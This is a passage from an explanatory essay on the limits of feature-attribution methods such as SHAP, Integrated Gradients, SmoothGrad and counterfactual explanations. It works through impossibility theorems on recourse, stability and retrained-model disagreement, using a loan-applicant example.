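The general proof has to construct such a pair of models for any input and any question of this kind. It does this by keeping the model fixed near the input and changing it far away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

It is enough to consider models that add up one function per feature, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). For these, feature j gets

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baseline

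Now choose a distance δ and add to gⱼ the function

c · max(0, |z − xⱼ| − δ)

which is zero whenever feature j is within δ of its present value. Nothing changes near the input, so the correct answer to the user's question stays the same. But if m is the average of max(0, |z − xⱼ| − δ) over the baseline, the attribution falls by c·m. Setting c = (φⱼ − t)/m moves it to any target t. One can therefore take a model for which the answer is "yes" and another for which it is "no", and give both the same attributions.

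This requires two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to contain the altered models. This is a mild condition for neural networks, since two extra ReLU units, which output max(0, z), are enough to build the added function. Second, the baseline must fall outside the region that the question concerns at least some of the time. Otherwise, m is zero and the added function has no effect on the attribution. A user could avoid the theorem by choosing a baseline very close to the input. For a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution is then the effect of a small change in that feature, which is what the user wanted to know.

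The theorem requires slightly more of a linear method than respecting sums of models. When the model is a function of income plus a function of savings, each feature's attribution must also depend only on that feature's function. Without this condition, a method could give income its slope at the input and assign the rest of the gap to savings. It would be additively complete and respect sums, yet Alice could answer her question perfectly from income's attribution. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement both meet the condition, because they are linear and give nothing to a feature that has no effect.

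Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that it is hard to repair the axioms by making them local. A local version of the dummy axiom, which would give zero to any feature that has no effect within distance δ of the input, contradicts additive completeness. For example, min(x, 1) is flat around x = 2, so the local axiom requires an attribution of zero there, while additive completeness requires an attribution of 1, the function's increase from a baseline of x = 0.

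### What the theorem leaves standing

Additive completeness and linearity are compatible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their appendix that SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The impossibility arises only when we also require that a user can answer questions about nearby inputs better with the attributions than by guessing.

Some later papers misinterpret the theorem. Caraker and colleagues cite it as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say it shows that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and infer that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. That doesn't follow, because Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree completely for Alice's two lenders, yet neither would help a user.

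Attributions are still useful for some purposes despite the theorem. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a feature's attribution is exactly the change in output from replacing its baseline value with its actual value. Alice's income attribution of −1 therefore correctly implies, for both lenders, that her score would rise by one point if she earned as much as the typical approved applicant. This relationship can fail when features interact. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of 1/2, but resetting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

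The theorem also concerns a single set of attributions. If Alice could get a second set for an income of $21,000, subtracting one total from the other would cancel the baseline outputs and give the change in her score. But she could learn the same thing by running the model on both inputs.

### Is the worst case typical?

One objection is that the models people train, unlike the worst model in the class, may be well-behaved enough that the sign of an attribution is usually a good guide.

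Bilodeau and colleagues give a simple family of models in which it often isn't. Let f(x) = ax² − x, with input x = 1 and a baseline distribution whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.75, such as the uniform distribution from −1.5 to 1.5. The output is a − 1 and the average baseline output is 0.75a. With only one feature, additive completeness fixes the attribution:

φ = (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

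The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a > 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a > 4. Between these values the two have opposite signs, although a user would expect them to match because the input lies above the average of the baseline. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the signs differ about 31% of the time.

The sign of the attribution carries almost no information here, even though its error rate of 31% is lower than that of a coin toss. The attribution is positive in only about three cases in 100,000, so a user who always answered "negative" without looking at it would also be wrong about 31% of the time. The error rate depends on the baseline. With a single baseline of 0, the attribution is a − 1, which has the wrong sign only when a is between 0.5 and 1, or 15% of the time.

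Someone who knew that the model had the form ax² − x could work out a from the size of the attribution φ, and then the slope, which is 8φ + 7. The richness of the model class matters because the user of a neural network has no such formula, and different models with the same attribution can have different slopes.

The same team also tested trained networks on eight datasets, some tabular and some made up of images. For each network, they compared the answers to the recourse and spurious-feature questions inferred from the attributions with the network's actual behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often came close to random guessing. The comparison included three methods that the theorem does not cover: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input. The failure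 therefore also occurs in ordinary trained networks, although eight datasets cannot establish how common it is elsewhere.

The evidence is more favourable for a different task, finding words whose removal changes the prediction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested attributions to single words on 100 inputs to a language model with under a billion parameters. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by regression, beat both a random ranking and a method that deletes one word at a time. But both methods do something close to removing words when they compute attributions, so one would expect them to do well, and the result is not evidence about small changes to an input. The scores also depended on how the words were removed. On one dataset, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness, the fall in predicted probability when its top words are removed, was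 0.658 when the words were deleted and 0.584 when a mask symbol replaced them.

The results are weaker where researchers compare attributions with direct interventions inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made this comparison for features extracted from a language model's activations by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network. Most of the associations between SHAP values and causal effects disappeared after statistical correction. SHAP kept some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect for an individual input. Attributions also recovered, well above chance, sentiment that the experimenters had inserted into a text, but failed to locate sentiment they had deleted. Agreement between attribution methods did not predict causal effects either, so a user cannot make up for one method's weakness by checking that a second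 one gives the same answer.

I think the objection is partly right. The theorem does not predict how an attribution will perform on a typical network, and attributions have a decent record on questions about removing features. But neither the theory nor the experiments give much reason to trust them on questions about small changes, the kind refused applicants tend to ask.

Users also sometimes wrongly infer from a large attribution that the feature is associated with the thing the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain gradients all assign non-zero attributions to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, one blood test might measure a disease marker plus some background noise, while a second test measures only the noise. The best model subtracts the second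 reading from the first, so the second test gets a non-zero attribution even though it can't predict the disease on its own. The attribution is correct about the model, which does use the second test, but it isn't evidence that the second test's result is associated with the disease.

Statistical tests can also address the much narrower worry that the top-ranked features would lose their places if the method had used more random samples, as in Goldwasser and Hooker's *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2025). A ranking can pass such a test and still mislead Alice about her income, because more sampling only brings the estimate closer to the same attribution.

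### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task, then evaluate the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. They report that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. For Alice, it takes one extra evaluation. With an income of $21,000, the model gives 4.1 for the first lender and 3.9 for the second.

Vaguer questions need more evaluations. Suppose the developer with the X-rays wants to know whether any change within some range noticeably moves the output. If a share q of the possible changes does so, the probability that n random trials all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5%, 59 trials are enough to find such a change with 95% probability. But if the output moves only when ten independent features are all in the upper half of their ranges, q is 1 in 1,024, and reaching the same probability takes roughly 3,000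 trials. The user also has to decide which changes are worth trying. Changing income while holding everything else fixed may produce an applicant unlike any the lender has seen, a problem that independent replacement also has.

Inference may be even harder for outsiders. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies an auditor who does not trust the company and can only request decisions with their explanations and check whether they are consistent. The number of requests needed depends on how local the explanations are, and it can become excessive when there are many features. An explanation that covers only a tiny region around one input is hard to check because other people's inputs rarely fall inside it.

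Explanations can still save queries if their form suits the auditor's question. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) finds that with counterfactual explanations, an auditor can check whether a classifier is sensitive to a particular feature in a single query. For a linear classifier, this works because the nearest input with the opposite decision lies straight across the boundary, so the difference between the two inputs points in the direction of the weights. A feature that doesn't change between them has a weight of zero.

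One can also build the task into the attribution method. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, do this for the internal parts of language models. The user chooses a loss function, and the method learns an order in which to keep the parts so that the loss stays low however many it keeps. They point out that the impossibility theorem does not apply, because the result is an ordering with no fixed total, and they present the method as an instance of what Bilodeau and colleagues called for. It took first place on a public benchmark for locating the parts responsible for a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The margin is less surprising because the training objective closely resembles the benchmark's own score, but the remedy is supposed to work by aiming directly at what the attribution is for. Once somebody has settled that purpose,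 the remaining question is whether the loss function captures what the user cares about.

### Why a saliency map can't hold both slopes and outputs

So far, attributions that account for the output have failed to describe the slope. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) had already found that attributions that describe the slope can also fail to account for the output. The paper studies saliency maps, which are feature attributions displayed as an image, for piecewise linear models. These models, which include ReLU networks, divide the inputs into regions and compute w·x + β within each, where the weights w and the constant β differ from region to region.

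Their two requirements are:

1. Weak dependence: within each region, the map S(x) does not change with x. It depends only on that region's w and β.
2. Completeness: some function ψ recovers the output from the map and the input, so that ψ(S(x), x) = f(x) for all models and inputs. In the version with a baseline x₀, ψ may also use x₀ and its map, and has to recover f(x) − f(x₀). In both versions ψ must actually make use of S(x).

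This completeness is weaker than additive completeness. It requires only that the output can be calculated from the numbers in the map, whatever they sum to. Any additively complete attribution satisfies the baseline version, because ψ can add up the entries.

Plain gradients satisfy weak dependence, since the gradient within a region is w, but they aren't complete. Consider max(0, x − k) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 4. The gradient is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input whether k is 1 or 2, but the output is 3 when k = 1 and 2 when k = 2.

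The general proof counts parameters. With D features, the linear function in one region has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), but the map has only D numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore have the same map. If ψ recovered the output from the map and the input, it would have to return both functions' values at every point in the region, which is impossible because two different linear functions cannot agree throughout an open region. The counting step works only for maps that vary continuously with the parameters. A discontinuous map could encode D + 1 numbers in D by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read it.

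With a baseline, there are two exceptions. If the network has no bias terms (the constants that its units add to their inputs), β is zero in every region, so nothing is lost. If the baseline and the input lie in the same region, subtracting one output from the other cancels β. The loan model is an example of the second exception, which is why multiplying Alice's slopes by the distance from the baseline was enough to convert them into contributions.

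Integrated Gradients is complete, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). All three inputs are in the same region, where the function's slope in x₁ is three times its slope in x₂, yet the feature with the larger attribution changes from x₂ to x₁.

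They find the first two results counter-intuitive, but whether one agrees depends on what the user wants to know. Between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), x₂ raised the output more than x₁ because x₂ has the larger slope along most of the path. The attribution misleads only a user who wants to know how the output would change if the inputs moved on from (1.5, 1.5).

### Giving credit to the biases

Their remedy is to stop asking the features to account for everything and to give each bias term in the network an attribution of its own. For a ReLU network with biases β₁, β₂, …, they prove that

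f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ + Σₖ βₖ · ∂f/∂βₖ

Doubling all the inputs and biases of a ReLU network doubles its output, and for any function that scales this way, the inputs and biases multiplied by their slopes add up to the output. The "full gradient" consists of the feature slopes ∂f/∂xⱼ and the bias terms βₖ · ∂f/∂βₖ. It is constant within each linear region, needs no baseline, and recovers the output exactly when combined with the input.

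For example, a small network could compute min(x, 1) as β₁ − max(0, β₂ − x), with both biases equal to 1. At x = 2, the attributions are 0 for x, 1 for β₁ and 0 for β₂. They reflect the function's zero slope at that point and add up to its output of 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would instead attribute the entire output to x.

However, full gradients violate implementation invariance, one of the two axioms on which Integrated Gradients is based, because they can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, a second network, x − max(0, x + β₃) with β₃ = −1, computes the same function as the first. At x = 0.5, full gradients assign 1 to β₁ and −1 to β₂ in the first network, which cancel, but assign 0 to β₃, the only bias in the second. A large network also has a great many biases, and few users would know what to do with a number for each.

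For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the terms into a single picture called FullGrad. It did well in their tests. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked least salient in ImageNet photographs, the network's output changed less with FullGrad than with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, which highlights broad image regions. When they removed the most salient pixels from another set of images and retrained the network, accuracy fell most with FullGrad.

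But the combined picture is again a saliency map with one number per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it too, as the researchers acknowledge, and somebody has to decide what to discard. The version that did best in those two tests discards the signs of the terms. It did poorly when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, which requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and against the 3. Keeping the signs improved the results on the digits but worsened them on the other two tests. The researchers advise practitioners to choose a version to suit the application.

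## Can an explanation change smoothly with the input and still show how to change the decision?

Alice wants an explanation that provides recourse, but she would also expect applicants with nearly the same finances to get similar advice, which is the usual argument for input stability. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no feature attribution can provide both recourse and stability. Their theorem covers every attribution method, whereas the hypothesis-testing result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies only to additively complete and linear ones. It even covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the original input and the counterfactual one is itself an attribution, with one number per feature.

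### Recourse sensitivity

What counts as recourse depends on what a person wants and what they can change. Fokkema and colleagues represent what the person wants with a utility function u(x, y), which measures how much someone with input x values changing it to y. The person is satisfied if this value reaches a threshold τ. For example, u(x, y) can be the new score f(y) if an applicant needs to pass a cut-off, or the gain f(y) − f(x) if they want to raise their score.

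The person can move a distance of at most δ, possibly with further limits, such as changing no more than k features. Let T(x) be the set of inputs that are within reach and satisfactory. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

In other words, the attribution, read as an arrow, must point towards at least one change that works. Suppose Alice can move a distance of 1.5. She needs 1.5 more points, so the arrows (1, 1) and (1, 0) both pass. Her earlier attribution of (−1, −1) fails because it points towards a lower score.

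This definition is lenient. When several directions work, the attribution can point in any of them, and when none works, it can be anything. The attribution's length has no meaning, so Alice learns which way to go but not how far. The stability requirement is also lenient, since φ only has to be continuous in x, which is weaker than limiting its rate of change with a constant L.

### The proof for f(x) = x²

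One example is a website that rejects profile photos with too little contrast. It measures contrast as f(x) = x², where x is the difference in average brightness between the person and the background. Suppose a user can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise f by at least 0.5.

A full step to the right, which makes the person brighter relative to the background, gains

(x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1

This is at least 0.5 when x ≥ −0.25. A full step to the left gains 1 − 2x, which is at least 0.5 when x ≤ 0.25. If a full step fails, so does any shorter step in the same direction.

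| Photo | Directions that work | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|
| x < −0.25 | Left | Negative |
| −0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.25 | Left and right | Negative or positive, but not zero |
| x > 0.25 | Right | Positive |

A continuous function that is negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25 must equal zero somewhere in between. Every user in between has recourse, but an attribution of zero doesn't show them which way to change their input. So no attribution for this model is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

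The conflict comes from users who can gain enough by moving either left or right. If users could change x by only 0.5, a step to the right would work only for x ≥ 0.25 and a step to the left only for x ≤ −0.25. Nobody in between could gain enough, so the attribution could pass through zero there, and φ(x) = 2x would satisfy both requirements. For this model, the conflict arises when δ ≥ √τ.

### The general theorem

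For any δ > 0 and any τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem holds under three mild conditions: utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some change of output satisfies a person who was not already satisfied, and people can move along some line segment longer than δ. The proof constructs a one-dimensional function with the same kind of overlap as the parabola and places it along that segment.

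In this theorem, every method fails on the same model, even a method designed for that model with perfect knowledge of it. Many other impossibility theorems leave open the possibility that each method fails on a different model. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to arise in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic term.

### How existing methods fail

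For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives 2x for any amount of noise. It fails only at x = 0, where it gives no direction although moving in either direction would work. However, its advice is unstable near 0. A user at −0.01 gets −0.02 and a user at 0.01 gets 0.02, so their explanations are almost the same number but point in opposite directions.

The counterexample for Integrated Gradients is f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0. Additive completeness requires the attribution to be e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Suppose a user at x = 2 can move by 1 and wants to halve the output. The attribution is −0.98, which points left, but moving left by 1 multiplies the output by about 20, and only a move to the right lowers it.

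This failure is partly due to reading a contribution as a direction. Dividing the contribution of −0.98 by the distance from the baseline gives an average slope of −0.49. The slope is negative, so a user who wants a lower output would move right, which is correct. The converted attribution fails only at x = 0. The theorem guarantees that some such failure remains, because the converted attribution is also continuous.

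Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem, because they show how to change the decision but can change abruptly with the input. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1, and the explanation is the shortest vector to the edge. This provides recourse to anyone who can reach the edge. But the explanation is (0.99, 0) for a person at (0.01, 0) and (−0.99, 0) for a person at (−0.01, 0), so a small change in the input reverses it. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them makes the explanation continuous.

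Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on two rejected profile photos. For one photo, the gradient-based methods and LIME with automatic image segments pointed towards higher contrast, while SHAP and LIME with hand-drawn segments did not. For the other photo, every method gave all pixels the same value, which was large and positive for LIME with hand-drawn segments, tiny and negative for SHAP, and zero for the rest. Brightening or darkening all pixels equally does not change the contrast, so none of these maps was useful. These results show that LIME and SHAP can fail in the same way as the methods with simple formulas, although two photos are too few to tell how often this happens.

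### Exactly which models cause the conflict

When people can change only a single feature, the paper characterises the problematic models exactly. Take a model with one feature, and let L be the set of inputs from which a move to the left works, R the set from which a move to the right works, and O the set where the person is already satisfied. A continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists if and only if we can assign everyone in these sets to an option that works for them, in such a way that

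- the "left" and "right" groups are separated, meaning that neither group overlaps the other or touches its boundary, and
- neither of these groups contains a boundary point of the "already satisfied" group.

For the parabola, L and R together cover the whole line, and neither covers it alone. A line cannot be split into two separated pieces, so the conflict is unavoidable. If everyone who could succeed by moving left could also succeed by moving right, the explanation could point right for everyone.

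Giving people more freedom to change their features can therefore remove the conflict. In the circle example, with no limit on how many features people change, the conflict occurs only when 1 ≤ δ < 2. When δ < 1, people near the centre cannot get out, so the attribution can be zero there. When δ ≥ 2, everyone inside can get out in any direction, so a single direction works for all of them.

When a person can change only one of several features, there is one group for raising each feature and another for lowering it, and all these groups must be separated from one another. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income or savings of at least $40,000, and applicants can raise one of the two by up to $15,000. Carol, with an income of $30,000 and savings of $20,000, can qualify only by raising her income. Dan, with the two amounts reversed, can qualify only by raising his savings. Applicants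 with $30,000 of each lie between them and can qualify by raising either. The advice must therefore jump from income to savings somewhere between Carol and Dan.

Sparsity makes this conflict worse. If applicants could change both features, with the same limit on total distance, raising both equally would work for Carol, Dan and everyone on the route through ($30,000, $30,000), because a distance of $15,000 along the diagonal adds about $10,600 to each feature. The conflict would remain only around ($25,000, $25,000), where the limit is just enough to reach the threshold by changing only one feature.

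### Restricting the models or accepting jumps

For a continuous model with a fixed cut-off, the nearest counterfactual is both continuous and recourse sensitive if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two accepted inputs is also accepted. Alice's original lender meets this condition. Her shortest route to approval is to add $7,500 to both income and savings, and an applicant with slightly more money needs to add slightly less. The either-or lender and the photo website don't meet it. The website, for example, accepts very bright and very dark subjects but not those in between. Fokkema and colleagues consider the condition too restrictive to be workable in general.

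They also prove, more generally, that if the set of satisfactory inputs varies continuously with x, the nearest counterfactual is continuous wherever it is unique. This suggests keeping the counterfactuals and accepting jumps at ties. When the goal is to pass a fixed cut-off, ties have measure zero, so a randomly drawn applicant would almost never be at one. But people near a tie have close neighbours who get very different advice. If people were spread evenly over the circle, 1% would be within 0.1 of its centre. For the either-or lender, the ties form a line where income equals savings, so many more people could be near one.

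If one property must be given up, Fokkema and colleagues would drop stability, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. That ranking looks less secure now that Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) have concluded in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse is not reliably beneficial and may cause harm at the level of the whole system. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that recourse can invalidate itself when many applicants follow it and the lender refits the model.

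### Giving more than one direction

Fokkema and colleagues prefer to change the form of the answer, and sketch an explanation that returns the set of all directions that work. For the parabola with δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the set is {left} below −0.25, {left, right} from −0.25 to 0.25, and {right} above 0.25.

Any two users whose photos differ by at most 0.5 now share at least one option, whereas a method that picks a single direction must give opposite advice to some users whose photos are arbitrarily close. The set of options still changes abruptly at −0.25 and 0.25, where an option appears or disappears. In the terms of set-valued analysis, the set is upper but not lower hemicontinuous.

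Reporting how much the user would gain by moving in each direction removes the remaining jumps. A user at x would see 2x + 1 for the right and 1 − 2x for the left. Both numbers change smoothly, and the user can check which of them reaches 0.5. This explanation gives two numbers for one feature, so the theorem does not rule it out. However, it is longer, and when people can change many features together, there are infinitely many directions, so someone has to choose which to list.

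An explanation can also describe the change in terms of a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected photo, and it lets the user choose between a lighter and a darker background. This works when the model is linear in features that people understand, a condition that is easy to meet in the contrast example but not for most neural networks.

### Other kinds of robust recourse

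Much of the research on "robust recourse" instead aims to ensure that a recommended change still works when something turns out differently than expected. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* sorts existing methods by what they can withstand, such as errors in a person's recorded features, changes to the model, or mistakes about how one feature affects another.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) also contains an impossibility result. Suppose the model's decision depends only on income, the applicant's only available action is to take a training course, and nobody is sure whether the course raises income. If it doesn't, the applicant can't change the decision. So no recommendation is certain to work under both causal assumptions, even if the course would in fact have led to approval.

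Aiming well past the decision boundary can protect against some surprises. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) notes that counterfactuals with higher model confidence tend to be more robust, and proposes letting users request a confidence level. Aiming farther does not make the advice continuous. If people in the circle example aimed for a radius of 1.2 instead of 1, the target would still be equally far from the centre in every direction.

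### Should explanations be stable where the model is not?

Suppose a lender adds two points to the score of anyone who earns at least $30,000. An applicant who earns $29,000 can gain two points with a small raise, but one who earns $31,000 cannot. An explanation that was nearly the same for both would mislead at least one of them, so input stability is the wrong requirement here.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) argue for stability using the example of nearby points with "similar labels", but their formal definition covers all pairs of inputs, whether or not their labels are similar.

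But the conflict with recourse also arises when the model is smooth. The function x² is smooth and almost flat around zero, so two neighbouring users there have nearly the same score. They also have the same two options, and their advice differs only because the method has to choose one for each of them. Users learn nothing about the model from such a jump, so it is reasonable to want it gone. A sensible stability axiom would forbid these jumps but allow those that reflect a jump in the model, whereas plain continuity in x forbids both.

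### What SmoothGrad gives up for stability

Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad is stable in the strong sense. If the model's gradient never exceeds G in length and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they give the constant L = G/(2σ). Their proof misses a factor of 2. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient has length 1, so their bound is 0.5/σ, but SmoothGrad changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at x = 0. Correcting the error gives L = G/σ, so SmoothGrad is still stable in the strong sense, but with a constant twice as large.

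The same bound holds for C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses unweighted Gaussian samples. With unlimited samples, C-LIME gives the same attributions as SmoothGrad. With finite samples, both are only approximately stable, although in the experiments they needed far fewer samples than the theory predicted.

More noise makes the explanation more stable but less local. The second lender from the previous section has a score that dips around Alice's income. If the score rises as steeply below the dip as above it, SmoothGrad with σ = $2,000 gives her income a slope of −0.95, close to the true slope of −1. With σ = $5,000, it gives +0.27.

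The second answer is wrong if Alice can raise her income by only $1,000, which would lower her score, but right if she can raise it by $10,000, which would add a point. The noise should therefore suit the size of the change a person can make, and a σ chosen only for stability may not suit it. Even a well-chosen σ cannot guarantee recourse, because SmoothGrad is continuous and so the theorem applies to it.

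### Smoothing the model itself

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, guarantee a different kind of stability. Their explanations are sets of features that should be enough for the prediction when all other features are masked. They call an explanation stable if unmasking more features never changes the predicted class. In one example, an image classifier recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but adding one patch changes the prediction to an axolotl.

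Their remedy, multiplicative smoothing, changes the model. It keeps each feature with probability λ, masks the rest, and averages the original model's outputs over these random masks. Adding one feature to the input makes a difference only when the random mask keeps it, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. The gap between the two most likely classes then shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature, and the prediction is safe for up to

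r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

added features, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities given the explanation. For example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/4, r is 1.4, so the prediction survives the addition of any one feature. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full input, limits how many features outside the explanation one can remove.

The guarantee reduces accuracy because a smaller λ hides more of the input from the model. Xue and colleagues found that the loss was especially large for ResNet50, an older type of image network, and smaller for transformers. The guarantee is also conservative. They divided each image into 64 patches, and at λ = 1/8 the formula can never certify more than four added patches, even when the model's confidence is 100%. In attacks on the smoothed model, predictions often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the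 image.

Multiplicative smoothing avoids the conflict between smoothness and recourse because it guarantees neither. Two almost identical images can still get very different sets of features, and a set that is enough for the current decision may not show how to change it. Its stability guarantee also holds only for the smoothed model, so a company would have to use that model for its actual decisions. Stability is easy to achieve if the explanation need not be sparse, since an explanation that includes every feature is always stable.

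Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the original model and weaken the guarantee instead. They estimate the share of possible additions of up to r features to the explanation that leave the prediction unchanged. For any model, 185 random additions are enough to estimate this share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They also found that mild smoothing can raise the share with little loss of accuracy.

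This measure can distinguish explanations that look alike. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same parts of an image, but SHAP's selection was more stable. However, the measure doesn't capture the worst case. If adding only one of 64 patches would change the prediction from goldfish to axolotl, the explanation still gets a high score because most small random additions leave that patch out.

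## Can a feature ranking stay the same when the model is retrained?

The stability guarantees above apply to a fixed model. But lenders retrain their models, and the main reason for a refusal can then depend on the random seed, as it did for Alice.

### Equally good models that disagree

Take again the two models that different seeds gave Alice's lender, 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂. Suppose the outcome the lender wants to predict is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. Suppose also that income and savings have the same average, a standard deviation of $10,000 each, and a correlation of ρ. Either model's predictions then differ from the ideal ones by 0.2(x₁ − x₂), up to sign, which adds

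0.2² · 2(1 − ρ) = 0.08(1 − ρ)

to the mean squared error. Without correlation, that is 8% of the noise. With a correlation of 0.9 it is only 0.8%, and the lender would have trouble telling either model from the best one.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class whose loss on the training data is within some ε of the lowest. Listing all its members is generally intractable (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026).

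In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on generated data with four features, the first two of which played exactly the same role. The networks' typical errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, on a target with a standard deviation of 4.91. At an input where the first two features were equal, SHAP ranked the second feature above the first for four networks and below it for the fifth. The fifth network had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to ignore it.

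### The theorem and its proof

Caraker and colleagues turned the Rashomon effect into an impossibility theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their importance to a whole model, for example by their average absolute SHAP value. The ranking has to be faithful to each model, stable (identical for all models) and total. The only assumption is that, for some pair of correlated features, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. For the two loan models, the proof goes as follows:

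1. A total ranking must order income and savings. Suppose it puts income first.
2. A stable ranking then puts income first for both models.
3. The second model gives savings more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

If the ranking puts savings first instead, it is not faithful to the first model. Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Doing so exposed two contradictions among the axioms they had planned to use elsewhere in the paper.

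Their slogan, that one can have any two of the three properties, holds only under a weaker definition of "faithful" than their formal one. The formal definition requires a ranking to place income above savings whenever the model gives income more importance. The two loan models order income and savings in opposite ways, so no stable ranking is faithful to both, even if it may leave pairs undecided. The weaker definition forbids a ranking to reverse a model's order but allows it to leave the pair undecided. Under that definition, giving up any one of the three properties removes the conflict.

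Neither version of the theorem is deep, because "stable" means one fixed ranking for all models, and one ranking cannot match two opposite ones. Caraker and colleagues call this trivial in an appendix that compares their theorem with Arrow's. It is harder to determine when equally good models disagree, how often, and by how much.

### Does the conflict survive a tolerance?

A stable ranking can be impossible even if it only has to agree with most retrained models instead of all of them. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks higher in half of the retrained models. Any fixed order of the two then agrees with only half of the models, so no ranking can reach even 60% agreement.

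This changes once the features differ in importance. Let Δ be the average gap in importance between two features, and σ the standard deviation of that gap over retrained models. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share is 16% when Δ = σ and about 2% when Δ = 2σ. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when Δ/σ exceeded 0.5, but below that it predicted 40% on average and the actual share was 18%. A tolerance for a few dissenting models therefore removes the conflict except between features of similar importance.

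Another option is to ignore reversals in which the two importances are nearly equal. In the linear example, changing the difference between the two weights by d, while keeping their sum, adds d²(1 − ρ)/2 to the mean squared error. With a correlation of 0.9 and ideal weights of 1 and 1, making either weight 0.4 larger than the other adds 0.008, as before. If the ideal weights are 1.5 and 0.5, making the savings weight 0.4 larger than the other means changing the difference by 1.4, which adds 0.098, about twelve times as much. As the correlation approaches 1, the added error goes to zero, so the Rashomon set eventually contains reversals larger than any fixed tolerance.

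Training may never produce those models, however. Ordinary least squares has no random seed, and over repeated samples of n people the difference between its two weights has a standard deviation of √(2/(n(1 − ρ))) in this example. That is 0.1 for 2,000 people and 0.01 for 200,000. Interchangeable features still swap places in half of the samples, but the difference between their weights soon becomes negligible as n grows. The claim by Caraker and colleagues that the ranking remains a coin flip even with infinite data applies only to rankings that must separate near-ties.

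### Boosting, Lasso and random forests

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, and each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on income, it also removes part of the signal that savings carries. Savings then has less to add, and income keeps its head start. Caraker and colleagues call the feature with the head start the first mover. They assume that the two features receive these shares of the splits:

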